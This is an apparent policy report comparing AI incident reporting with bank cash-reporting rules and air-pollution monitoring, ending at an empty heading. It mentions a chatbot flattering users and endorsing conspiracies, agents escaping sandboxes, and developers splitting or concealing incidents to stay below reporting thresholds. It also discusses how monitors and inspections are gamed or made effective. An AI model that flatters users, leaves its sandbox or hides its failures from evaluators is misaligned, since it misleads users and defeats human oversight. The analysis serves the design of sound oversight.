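Complaints have already worked as an alert for a chatbot, without any formal test. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users began posting that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that this fault affected nearly everyone and produced entertaining posts. A fault that affected only a few people and was dull to read about would not spread on social media, so they argue for a permanent reporting system whose results oblige someone to act.

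The 38.3% quoted earlier is the share of incidents in generative-AI cloud services that engineers and customers, rather than monitors, reported. For other cloud services, the share was only 13.7%. Both figures come from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which used Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024.

| Microsoft cloud incidents | Generative AI | Other services |
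|---|---|---|
| Reported by people | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Monitor alerts that were false | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Human reports that were false | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to fix (the company's units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

For generative AI, human reports were more precise than the monitors' alerts, while for other services they were slightly less precise. Chen and colleagues attribute the monitors' weakness partly to the fact that many were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. Nearly half of the AI services were also still in development or preview. A monitor can easily count failed requests, and one in the study raised an alert when more than 4% failed within an hour. But a model that returns nonsense has still technically answered the request, and users were often the ones who noticed.

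The 38.3% leaves out incidents that neither a person nor a monitor noticed, so it doesn't measure how much the monitors missed. It is also weak evidence about harm to people, because about 85% of the high-severity incidents that Chen and colleagues examined closely were slow performance or failed deployments, and only 14.5% were bad output. The data end in early 2024, and the monitors may have improved since. Human reports had a drawback too, because 14.3% had to move from one team to another, compared with about 9% of monitor alerts.

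### What AI incident databases lack

The public databases of AI incidents collect a different kind of record from VAERS. VAERS receives reports of individual patients who had a named vaccine, while the AI Incident Database and the incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) mostly collect news stories about any AI system. Dai, Raji and colleagues explain that researchers can count these stories by type and severity but can't combine them into a finding about one product. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that news-based records also lack the activity logs and system details needed to work out what went wrong.

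News coverage can rise far faster than harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matches in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. A cumulative sum on the raw matches would have raised an alert, although the increase was largely in news coverage.

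Their own estimate is based on conversations instead of headlines. Using OpenAI's published figures and assuming that other chatbots behave similarly, they estimate 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, about 1.7 times as many. But conversations in which users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%. A regulator would use the falling share to judge whether chatbots became safer and the rising total to plan crisis services.

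Both figures are uncertain. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for rough uncertainty in their estimates, they gave a weight of only 59% to the conclusion that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. They also relied on one company's classification of its own conversations and extrapolated from it to competitors that had published nothing comparable.

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which someone can check the news against a fuller record. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's collision reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The two monthly counts were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. When Abraham and colleagues used each source to sort the months into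 six phases of risk, the phases matched in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Part of the gap arises because the database also includes some crashes outside California.

Delay also hinders weekly monitoring. Self-driving car incidents reached the database an average of 170 days after they happened, so a weekly test would cover incidents from many months earlier. For deepfakes, the typical delay since 2021 was one day, short enough for a timely test.

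Companies that disclose more incidents can look worse in incident counts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, warns that developers with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in its counts, and that one independent research site supplies its largest block of records. The registry records a coordinated attack once, however many victims there were. An alert threshold based on those counts would first flag the developers that publish most, and they could avoid the alert by publishing less.

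*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI inflates the count in the AI Incident Database, while more incidents go unreported as the technology becomes routine and they lose their news value. It says under-reporting is probably by far the larger effect. Slow harms are the most likely to be missing. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event anyone would report, and that none of its records contains a child's own account.

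To run the tests that drug regulators use, an AI database would need reports of individual experiences, each with a date and the exact version of the system. It would also need to know how much people used that version and, for Dai and colleagues' method, which groups used it. Chatbot developers already count their users and conversations, as car companies count miles, but no law yet requires them to publish those counts alongside complaints.

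## Bank reporting: the $10,000 threshold and how customers and banks respond to it

American banks must report their customers under two rules, one for large amounts of cash and one for suspicious activity. Some customers respond to the cash rule by splitting their deposits into smaller ones. Banks can respond to the suspicion rule by reporting people they hardly suspect, because the government punishes them for failing to report but not for false alarms.

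### The currency report and the suspicious activity report

| | Currency transaction report (CTR) | Suspicious activity report (SAR) |
|---|---|---|
| What requires it | More than $10,000 in cash in one business day | The bank suspects a crime |
| Minimum amount | As above | None for abuse by bank insiders, otherwise $5,000 or $25,000 |
| Origin | Treasury regulation of 1972 | Congress authorised it in 1992; banks have filed it since 1996 |
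| Reports in fiscal year 2025 | 21.5 million | 4.8 million |
| Change proposed in Congress | $30,000, adjusted for inflation every five years | Higher minimums in some cases, such as $10,000 instead of $5,000 |

The yearly totals come from FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury bureau that collects both reports from about 335,000 banks, casinos, money transmitters and other filers.

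The currency transaction report (CTR) is a volume-based trigger and implies no wrongdoing. A restaurant that deposits its weekend takings sets it off just as a drug dealer does. The suspicious activity report (SAR) is closer to an anomaly-based trigger, except that the bank decides what counts as abnormal. The government deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that money launderers could not rely on a simple rule to avoid a report.

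The $10,000 CTR threshold has never changed, so inflation has lowered it in real terms to about a seventh of its original level. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that $10,000 in 1972 had the buying power of about $72,880 in 2023. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014.

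Congress told the Treasury to review the thresholds and report by January 2022, but the report was still overdue in September 2026. In January 2026 a House committee voted 30 to 24 for the bill in the table, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House committee advances three ABA-backed bills* (2026). PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the same committee in September that his department was working on higher thresholds. The department might also give banks credit for how long they have known a customer. FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' compliance programmes in April 2026, but these do not change the two reports, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026).

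From April to September 2025, FinCEN also lowered the CTR threshold to $200 for money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border. Some evidence supports treating these businesses differently. GAO found that in fiscal year 2023 law enforcement agencies opened 9.8% of recent CTRs from money services businesses, compared with 2.7% of those from banks and credit unions. But anyone who wants to avoid the lower threshold has a reason to do business just outside those ZIP codes.

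### Structuring

A customer with $27,000 in cash knows that one deposit will produce a report and that three deposits of $9,000 might not. Splitting cash this way to avoid a report is called structuring. A fixed, published threshold makes structuring easy because the customer doesn't have to guess the limit.

Since 1987 banks have had to add up a day's cash transactions, across all their branches, if they know that the same person made them or benefits from them. Three $9,000 deposits on one day therefore count as $27,000. The rule doesn't cover deposits on different days, and a bank can't add up deposits it doesn't know about, such as those at another bank.

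The rules against structuring cover some of that gap. GAO explains that structuring is itself a federal crime and that a bank must file a SAR if it suspects it. A customer who splits a deposit may therefore avoid a routine report but trigger a more serious one. Officials from many law enforcement agencies told GAO that the CTR requirement pushes criminals into behaviour that is easier to detect. Publishing the threshold also helps prosecutors, who may need to prove that a suspect knew about it. Homeland Security Investigations worried that raising the threshold would make that knowledge harder to prove.

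Banks reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring in each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2023* (2024) puts the figure for that year at about 1.3 million. Neither FinCEN nor GAO estimates how many of these suspicions were correct or how much structuring the banks missed. Some were probably false alarms, because a customer who dislikes sharing personal information can look to a bank much like one who is hiding drug money. Bank staff told GAO that customers uncomfortable giving such information sometimes cancel a large transaction or break it up.

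Banks are allowed to share information with each other to detect money laundering, which could reveal deposits split among several banks. More than 7,200 institutions have registered to do so, but only about 65,000 suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned shared information. Most banks seem to rely on their own records, much as an AI company does when someone misuses AI through accounts with several developers.

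The aggregation rule also burdens honest customers. One large bank told GAO that it collects identifying details from anyone who brings in $500 or more in cash, in case the day's transactions total more than $10,000. Most of that information never goes into a report. Aggregation can also make reports less useful. One bank described CTRs with more than 750 parties, and investigators said that large combined reports can mix unrelated transactions and make the money harder to follow.

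### Takáts's model of crying wolf

For SARs, the problem is how banks behave when they are unsure. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that can pay to monitor a transfer and receive a private, sometimes wrong, signal about whether it is money laundering. The bank can't convey everything it knows in a short report, and nobody can later reconstruct what it knew at the time, so the government sees only whether the bank reported the transfer and uses that to decide how hard to investigate. If the government proves laundering in a transfer that the bank did not report, it fines the bank, but it never fines the bank for reporting an innocent customer.

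Suppose that 200 of 10,000 transfers are laundering and that the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal marks 180 of the 200 as suspicious, along with 980 of the 9,800 innocent transfers. In Takáts's model, the government chooses how much effort to put into investigations, but the effect is easier to see if investigators can always check 580 transfers.

| What the bank reports (invented example) | Reports | Share of reports that are laundering | Laundering cases found in 580 investigations |
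|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | about 12 |
| Transfers marked suspicious | 1,160 | 15.5% | about 90 |
| Everything | 10,000 | 2% | about 12 |

Investigators do no better with 10,000 reports than with none, because either way they have to choose at random. Even an investigator with no alert fatigue can't tell which reports the bank took seriously.

The bank may still choose to report everything. Reporting a transfer that looks innocent saves the bank money when

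q × I × F > c.

Here q is the chance that the transfer is laundering even though it looks innocent, I is the chance that the government would uncover an unreported case, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing a report. This is the earlier rule for weighing a missed event against a false alarm, except that it counts only what the bank itself pays. The fine replaces the harm of a missed event, and the filing cost replaces the harm of a false alarm, which leaves out the harm to the innocent customer and the time that investigators waste.

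In the example, 20 of the 8,840 transfers that look innocent are laundering, so q is about 0.23%. If the government would uncover 1% of unreported laundering and a report costs $50 to file, the bank will report everything once the fine exceeds about $2.2 million. If monitoring costs $5 a transfer, the bank won't monitor at all when the fine is below about $60,000. As the fine rises from zero, detection therefore improves and then gets worse. Takáts calls this the information Laffer curve, after the curve that shows tax revenue falling when tax rates become too high.

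Based on the model, Takáts recommends lower fines where banks are over-reporting, and a period free of fines for banks with a good reporting record. He would also charge banks a fee for each report, so that they take into account how it dilutes other banks' reports. The government could return the money to the banking industry as a whole, so the fee would discourage needless reports without making banks poorer overall. But the fee has to be moderate, because too high a fee would stop banks from reporting even suspicious transfers. In the example, with a $2 million fine, this would happen at a total cost of about $3,000 a report.

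Takáts also concludes that the fine should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful. A government that takes the crime more seriously investigates more, so it is more likely to catch a bank that fails to report. If it uncovers 2% of unreported cases instead of 1%, the fine that makes the bank report everything falls from $2.2 million to $1.1 million. By this reasoning, the higher fines that followed the USA Patriot Act of 2001 may have been a mistake. Cheaper reporting also lowers the fine needed. If software cuts the cost of a report from $50 to $5, a fine of about $220,000 is enough.

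FinCEN's April 2026 proposal moves slightly toward Takáts's position. In it, FinCEN acknowledges that a bank can't detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. Whether banks report less defensively will depend on whether examiners and prosecutors accept this after a bank misses a serious case.

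### Whether the evidence fits the model

Takáts found that American data from around 2001 were consistent with the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the number of SARs banks filed grew about twice as fast after 2001 as before. But money-laundering prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

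The timing is less convincing than the overall pattern. Prosecutions began to fall before FinCEN levied its first fines, although other penalties were already rising. Prosecutors may also have had other priorities after the attacks of September 2001, and the data can't separate that effect from the effect of the penalties.

Italian evidence is more favourable to enforcement. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections by the authorities. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that more pressure improves reporting when banks start out doing too little. But it shows that a rise in reports after tougher enforcement doesn't by itself prove that banks are reporting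 excessively.

The American debate often focuses on how few reports investigators use. Warren Davidson, who chairs a House subcommittee on illicit finance, said at a 2026 hearing that law enforcement looks at only 5.4% of CTRs and that banks file many "defensive SARs" that serve no useful purpose, according to EIN Presswire's *National Security, Illicit Finance, and International Financial Institutions Subcommittee Reviews Financial Crimes*. The 5.4% figure comes from GAO, which found that agencies had opened about 9 million of the 167 million CTRs filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. The figure covers only use of FinCEN's own portal, and several large agencies also search copies on their internal systems. The opened reports weren't necessarily useful, either, since a user can download 5,000 at a time.

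The figure is also weak evidence for crying wolf, because the model is about SARs, whereas a bank must file a CTR whether or not it suspects the customer. FinCEN's annual review gives the number of searches and cases but not the share of SARs that anyone used, so it can't show how many were defensive.

The available data suggest that suspicious activity reports (SARs) start more investigations than currency transaction reports (CTRs) do, although banks file far fewer of them. The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigation division opened 11.7% of its cases in fiscal year 2025 because of a bank report or a similar filing. SARs prompted 89% of those cases and CTRs 9%. The Government Accountability Office reports that about 35 of the division's cases a year began with a CTR from 2020 to 2022, or roughly one for every half-million CTRs.

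Investigators mostly use the reports as an archive, starting with a suspect and searching for the name. In 88.6% of the tax investigators' new cases, at least one filing was linked to the main subject. The filing may not have helped, because someone who runs a cash business and evades tax would often have CTRs on file anyway. Still, searching by name weakens one assumption of Takáts's model, that the government learns only whether a report exists. Excessive reporting ("crying wolf") does the most damage when reports are meant to work as alerts, because an analyst has to read through the extra reports to find a crime that nobody has noticed. It hardly hinders an investigator who is searching for a particular suspect.

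An archive of reports can also become useful years later, when someone who looked harmless comes under suspicion, so early use understates its value. GAO's data partly support this. Agencies opened 5.7% of CTRs within three years of filing, 6.6% within five and 7.6% within nine, although each figure covers a different set of filing years. The share opened was about a third higher after nine years than after three, but more than 92% of reports were still unopened.

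The number of reports opened doesn't measure how useful each one was. One CTR that reveals a hidden account could matter more than thousands that confirm an address. In GAO's survey, 91% of the agencies with direct access to CTRs called them important, although about 90% said they could have used SARs instead. Only 60% of the agencies replied. FinCEN's estimate implies that each CTR costs banks about $3.40, or about $63 for each one opened through the portal. Some banks put the cost at up to $81 per CTR, which would be about $1,500 for each one opened.

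Raising the threshold would reduce that cost, but the size of a transaction is a poor guide to whether investigators will want the report. In fiscal year 2023, agencies opened 3.4% of the CTRs for more than $50,000 and 2.2% of the smaller ones. A $20,000 threshold would have cut that year's filings by 65%, but more than half of the CTRs that agencies opened were for $20,000 or less. The type of business is a better guide. Agencies opened only 1.5% of the CTRs that involved petrol stations, and officials from three federal agencies, including the tax investigators, favoured exempting more low-risk cash businesses. In signal detection theory, raising the threshold is a move along the same curve, because it cuts filings but also loses useful reports. Better exemptions could move the government to a better curve, where the same cut in filings loses fewer useful reports.

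### What carries over to AI incident reporting

An AI developer can stay under a published threshold by counting one recurring failure as several small incidents, just as a bank customer can split a large deposit into smaller ones. Banking rules add related transactions together and make deliberate splitting an offence. This works because the customer splits the deposit but the bank keeps the records. An AI developer that reports its own failures would do both, so enforcing a similar rule would require an auditor or whistleblower.

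The same difference limits how far Takáts's advice on fines applies to AI regulation. Banks in his model are honest informants about other people, so a large fine distorts what they report without deterring any crime of their own. This fits an AI company deciding whether to refer a user to the police. A heavy penalty for silence would push the company towards over-reporting, and automated reports would make over-reporting easier. When the incident is the developer's own failure, the fine also has to discourage concealment. Because penalties under the American AI laws are so small, under-reporting is the greater danger at present. FinCEN, by comparison, imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025.

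Regulators who receive AI reports will also have limited time to read them. Bank reports contain names, addresses and account numbers, so they remain useful even when nobody reads them on arrival. In GAO's survey, 94% of agencies used the account numbers at least occasionally. An archive of AI reports would need equivalent details, such as the exact model version and the organisation affected. But the most urgent reports, such as a warning that agents have left their sandbox, can't wait years for someone to search for them. They would need their own channel, with staff obliged to act on them.

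The hardest part of bank reporting to reproduce for AI incidents is a common unit like the dollar. A bank clerk can count cash immediately, and deposits of $4,000 and $7,000 add up to $11,000, but a sandbox escape can't be added to a thousand deepfakes in the same way. A regulator could estimate the damage in dollars, but often only months after the incident, and some harms have no market price. Counts of images or unauthorised connections work only within a single type of incident, so a law covering several types would have to rely on severity ratings or listed-event triggers.

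Numerical thresholds in AI law can also become outdated, as the CTR threshold did. As computing becomes cheaper, more developers will be able to train models above the American laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The threshold could also miss dangerous models if better methods let developers build equally dangerous ones with less computing. Lawmakers could set a date for reviewing the number, but a deadline doesn't guarantee a review, as the Treasury's overdue report shows.

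## Air-pollution alerts: when the monitored party runs the monitor

Local governments in China and the United States have run the monitors that show whether they meet national air-pollution targets, much as AI developers monitor themselves. Economists have used satellite measurements to find what the official readings left out.

### Readings just below the target

From 2001 to 2010, the Chinese government graded 113 cities partly on their number of "blue-sky days", when an air-pollution index stayed at 100 or below. Under the rules for 2006 to 2010, a city earned 20 points if more than 85% of its days qualified and none if fewer than 30% did. Between those levels, each extra day was worth about a tenth of a point. A city could gain a day by cleaning the air or by reporting a slightly lower index.

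Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, looked for signs of the second. They obtained the unpublished daily concentrations behind the index and focused on PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, which caused about 74% of the failed days. They tested for a break in the distribution of readings at the limit, which is 150 micrograms per cubic metre in this invented example.

| PM10 reading | Days in City A | Days in City B |
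|---|---|---|
| 121–130 | 42 | 42 |
| 131–140 | 38 | 38 |
| 141–150 (passes) | 34 | 50 |
| 151–160 (fails) | 30 | 14 |
| 161–170 | 26 | 26 |

Air quality varies gradually, so if a city reports honestly, its counts should change smoothly across the limit, as City A's do. City B has 16 more days than City A just below the limit and 16 fewer just above it, as it would if officials had lowered 16 readings by a few micrograms. The test takes the logarithm of the curve's height just above the limit and subtracts the logarithm of its height just below. With these bins, the result is ln(30/34) = −0.13 for City A and ln(14/50) = −1.27 for City B. If City B's true pattern were the same as City A's, a split this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. The full test fits a smooth line on each side of the limit to avoid counting the ordinary slope as a break.

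Ghanem and Zhang found a significant break in 61 cities, or 55% of those they could test. Chance alone would have produced about six. Beijing, Tianjin and Chongqing were among the 61, but Shanghai was not. The breaks disappeared when Ghanem and Zhang moved the test to arbitrary levels of 100 and 200 micrograms.

A break can have innocent causes. Someone may habitually round 151 down to 150. The index formula also creates breaks in unmanipulated data for some pollutants, which is why Ghanem and Zhang tested concentrations instead. A city might close factories or restrict driving on a day when pollution could exceed the limit, which does clean the air. Ghanem and Zhang argue that this would add days below the limit without producing a sharp break, because no city can control its air that precisely. The argument wouldn't work for bank deposits, because customers choose the exact amount and a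 break can appear even when every figure is true.

The test also misses manipulation by officials who subtract the same amount every day, because this shifts the whole curve without creating a break in it. To look for this kind of manipulation, Ghanem and Zhang compared 13 pairs of neighbouring cities on days with similar weather and visibility. In nine pairs, the reported pollution differed in ways the weather didn't explain, mostly on days with little wind and good visibility, which makes residents less likely to doubt a report of clean air.

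### Cleaner air on scheduled days

American local governments found a way to game their monitors without changing any readings. Many particle monitors use filters that staff must collect and analyse, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets some sites sample only one day in six, which saves about $20,000 a site each year. The EPA publishes the sampling calendar in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air near 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days.

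The satellite detected 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's average in the previous month was above the annual limit, and it vanished when pollution was far below the limit. Sites monitored daily showed no gap, and sites monitored every third day had a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero.

Zou also studied 490 sites that stopped monitoring. The gap closed after they stopped, mainly because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days. This suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on those days without making up for it on the others. Local governments may have helped to coordinate the cuts. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. But the extra warnings made up only about 100 of the 6,232 issued, so they can't explain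 much of the gap. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which usually have spare capacity and can more easily choose when to run.

Even a 1.6% gap can matter near a limit. If pollution at ground level changed by the same percentage as the satellite measure, the official average would be about 1.3% too low, even with accurate readings, because the monitored days would be cleaner than the year as a whole. A county with a true average of 15.1 micrograms would then report 14.9 and meet the annual limit of 15. With a 7% gap, a county at 15.8 would also pass.

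### Monitors that go dark

In September 2013 a monitor in Jersey City stopped for 13 days, its longest outage in a decade. During the outage, officials closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing huge traffic jams nearby. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, and the monitor had stopped three days before the lanes closed, which is consistent with an ordinary breakdown. But the coincidence prompted Mu, Rubin and Zou to check the monitor's record in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (2021).

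Mu and colleagues used the pollution alerts that local agencies issue when they forecast bad air. The Jersey City monitor normally recorded data on 88% of days. Across 21 alerts from 2007 to 2014, that share fell by about 28 percentage points on the day of the alert. To test whether the drop was due to chance, the researchers assigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times and compared the week around each alert with more distant days. Only 1.4% of these shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one.

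They then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. About 159 had an unusual pattern around alerts, compared with about 68 expected by chance. More than half of these monitors were in 14 metropolitan areas, including 23 of the 86 tested around Phoenix. Monitors in counties that had broken the air standards were more likely to have the pattern.

EPA officials said agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for bad air. This is plausible for a single monitor, but it doesn't easily explain why the pattern is more common where governments risk penalties. Whatever the motive, the missing readings make the air look cleaner than it was. Mu and colleagues estimated those readings from nearby monitors and from atmospheric models that use satellite data. They estimated that fine-particle pollution at the flagged monitors exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic meter on 23% of the missing days.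 At the other monitors, estimated pollution on missing days was similar to pollution on recorded days.

The EPA's rules do little to deter outages. A monitor can miss up to 25% of its scheduled samples in a quarter, and the EPA generally leaves the missing days out of its calculations. In Mu and colleagues' model of self-monitoring, an operator will report every bad day only if the penalty for a missing day is at least as large as the penalty for another recorded violation plus the cost of taking the reading. If the penalty for a missing day is smaller than that, an operator who expects a bad reading does better to switch the monitor off.

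### What automation revealed in China

Chinese cities faced deadlines in 2013 and 2014 to connect their monitors to a system that sends readings to the central government in real time. Local officials could no longer review the figures before passing them on. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings just before and after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35% of the average after automation. The PM10 instruments were the same as before, and satellite measurements showed no change in air pollution.

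The earlier reports had therefore left out a substantial share of the pollution. When Greenstone and colleagues reconstructed the old data from satellite and weather records, the corrected average was 29% higher than reported. The jump is too large to come only from days just over the limit, so the test for a break had detected only part of the underreporting. After automation, the readings no longer clustered below the limits.

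Under-reporting varied widely between cities and was greater in poorer and more polluted ones. Of the 74 cities with continuous data, 33 showed a significant jump, and in 12 the estimated jump was above 75 micrograms. Greenstone and colleagues found no significant jump for sulphur dioxide, which rarely determined the index.

The estimates account for season and weather, which matters because many cities switched to the new system on 1 January, when winter pollution is high. Satellites would also have detected a real change in pollution. The new system required 20 hours of data a day instead of 12, but Greenstone and colleagues checked that this alone did not produce the jump.

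Automated systems that send readings instantly did not end the gaming, because officials could still filter the air before the detectors measured it. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that police in Xi'an arrested five local environmental officials for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors.

An outside firm that runs a city's monitoring stations may still be biased, because a firm that wants more business from the city has a reason to please its officials. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a paper on the firms that operate Chinese monitoring stations, reports a clear drop in air pollution around the time a city and its assigned firm sign a contract. Monitors run by parties without such ties are harder to influence. *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* reports statistically significant differences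 between local stations and monitors at American embassies and consulates in five cities.

### How often an inspector has to come

Suppose a violation gains the monitored party g. If an inspector comes and catches it, it pays F, which includes any gain the inspector takes back. The inspector comes with probability p and, once there, finds the violation with probability d. The expected penalty is then p × d × F. Breaking the rule doesn't pay when that is at least as large as g, which means

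p ≥ g / (d × F).

With g = 1, F = 20 and d = 0.5, the inspector has to come at least 10% of the time. A better inspector or a larger penalty allows fewer visits. If d falls to 0.1, the minimum rises to 50%.

Unpredictable inspections deter more violations than the same number of scheduled ones. Suppose the penalty is ten times what a party gains from breaking the rule for a day, and the budget allows about 36 visits a year. If the inspector publishes the dates, the party risks a penalty only on those days and can break the rule on the other 329. If each day instead has an independent 10% chance of a visit, the expected penalty equals the gain every day. The chances have to be independent, because a party that knows the inspector comes exactly once a quarter can break the rule after the visit until the next quarter begins. With the same penalty and gain, the EPA's budget of one day in six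 would be more than enough for deterrence if the days were random.

Zou points out two practical obstacles to random monitoring. Filter monitors need staff on site, which is hard to arrange at short notice, and local polluters might learn of a random calendar drawn up in advance. Sampling more often avoids both problems, and the much smaller gap at sites monitored every third day suggests that it works.

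The rule fails if the penalty is too small. With F = 1.5 and d = 0.5, even daily visits would carry an expected penalty of only 0.75, less than the gain. The gain can also rise, as it does when a county is close to its limit. If g triples to 3, the 10% inspection rate has to triple too. An inspector who gives notice, or hopes for a contract, may also find much less than the rule assumes.

A penalty can't deter a violation that the monitored party doesn't know about or can't prevent. An AI developer may not know that its agents have left their sandbox. But it chooses whether to monitor a test, keep the logs and read them, so the rule can apply to those decisions.

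### Applying the inspection rule to AI developers

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, much like inspectors whose visit is announced in advance. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that this testing could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Such testing also can't show whether a company's monitors cover all its internal uses of a model or how staff respond to alerts. Apollo had an interest in the paper's conclusion because it evaluates AI systems and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the breach supports that conclusion.

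On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic began first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

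Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* describes the terms under which six METR staff work at Anthropic. They have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers or model architecture, although Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture when there is a strong enough reason. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

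OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord on outside auditors that AI companies signed at the White House in late September. By the end of November, METR had been inside Anthropic for about six weeks, while OpenAI had agreed to a more limited first phase.

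The dispute over access also affects employees. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a reprint of a CNBC report from October, describes OpenAI's dismissal of three staff for allegedly breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed one former employee's claim that colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if staff think they could lose their jobs for talking to them, which lowers d in the inspection rule.

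### Independence and the size of the team

Accenture's role raises the same concern as the contracts in China. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

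In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people are too few to audit a leading AI developer, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security is much more positive and hopes other developers will do the same.

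Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but deterrence doesn't require them to. Suppose they can examine 2% of the company's test and training runs closely and have a 50% chance of finding a concealed problem in each. By the inspection rule, concealment stops being worthwhile if the company would lose at least 100 times as much from exposure as it would gain from concealment. The loss might be that large for a serious incident, but probably not for a small lapse. The team would also have to choose the runs itself, from a complete list and without warning, because staff who suggest which runs to examine can steer the evaluators away from the worst ones.

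At Anthropic, problems are exposed mainly through publication, so METR's freedom to publish matters as much as having desks at the company. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo wants evaluators to test developers' specific safety claims and publish the results. A claim that monitors cover every internal agent, for example, is easier to check than a general assurance that the company is careful.

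An embedded evaluator could also borrow two tests from air monitoring. The first looks for a break at the reporting threshold. If a developer scores each incident for severity and must report those above a threshold, the evaluator can check whether too many fall just below it. Suppose incidents close to the threshold should split evenly. If 30 incidents fall there, 21 below and 9 above, chance would produce a split at least that favourable to the company about 2% of the time. With ten incidents split seven to three, the figure is 17%, so the test would be weak for a developer with few incidents. The evaluator also couldn't tell from a break alone whether the company had misclassified incidents or reduced their harm before they reached the threshold.

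The second is a calibration check. Every two weeks, American agencies expose certain monitors to gas of a known concentration. If the reading is too far off, the agency discards all data since the last successful check. An evaluator could apply the same rule to planted incidents. If the developer's monitor missed a harmless planted sandbox escape, the developer could no longer cite the absence of alerts since the last successful check as evidence that nothing had happened.

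### Missing data as a trigger

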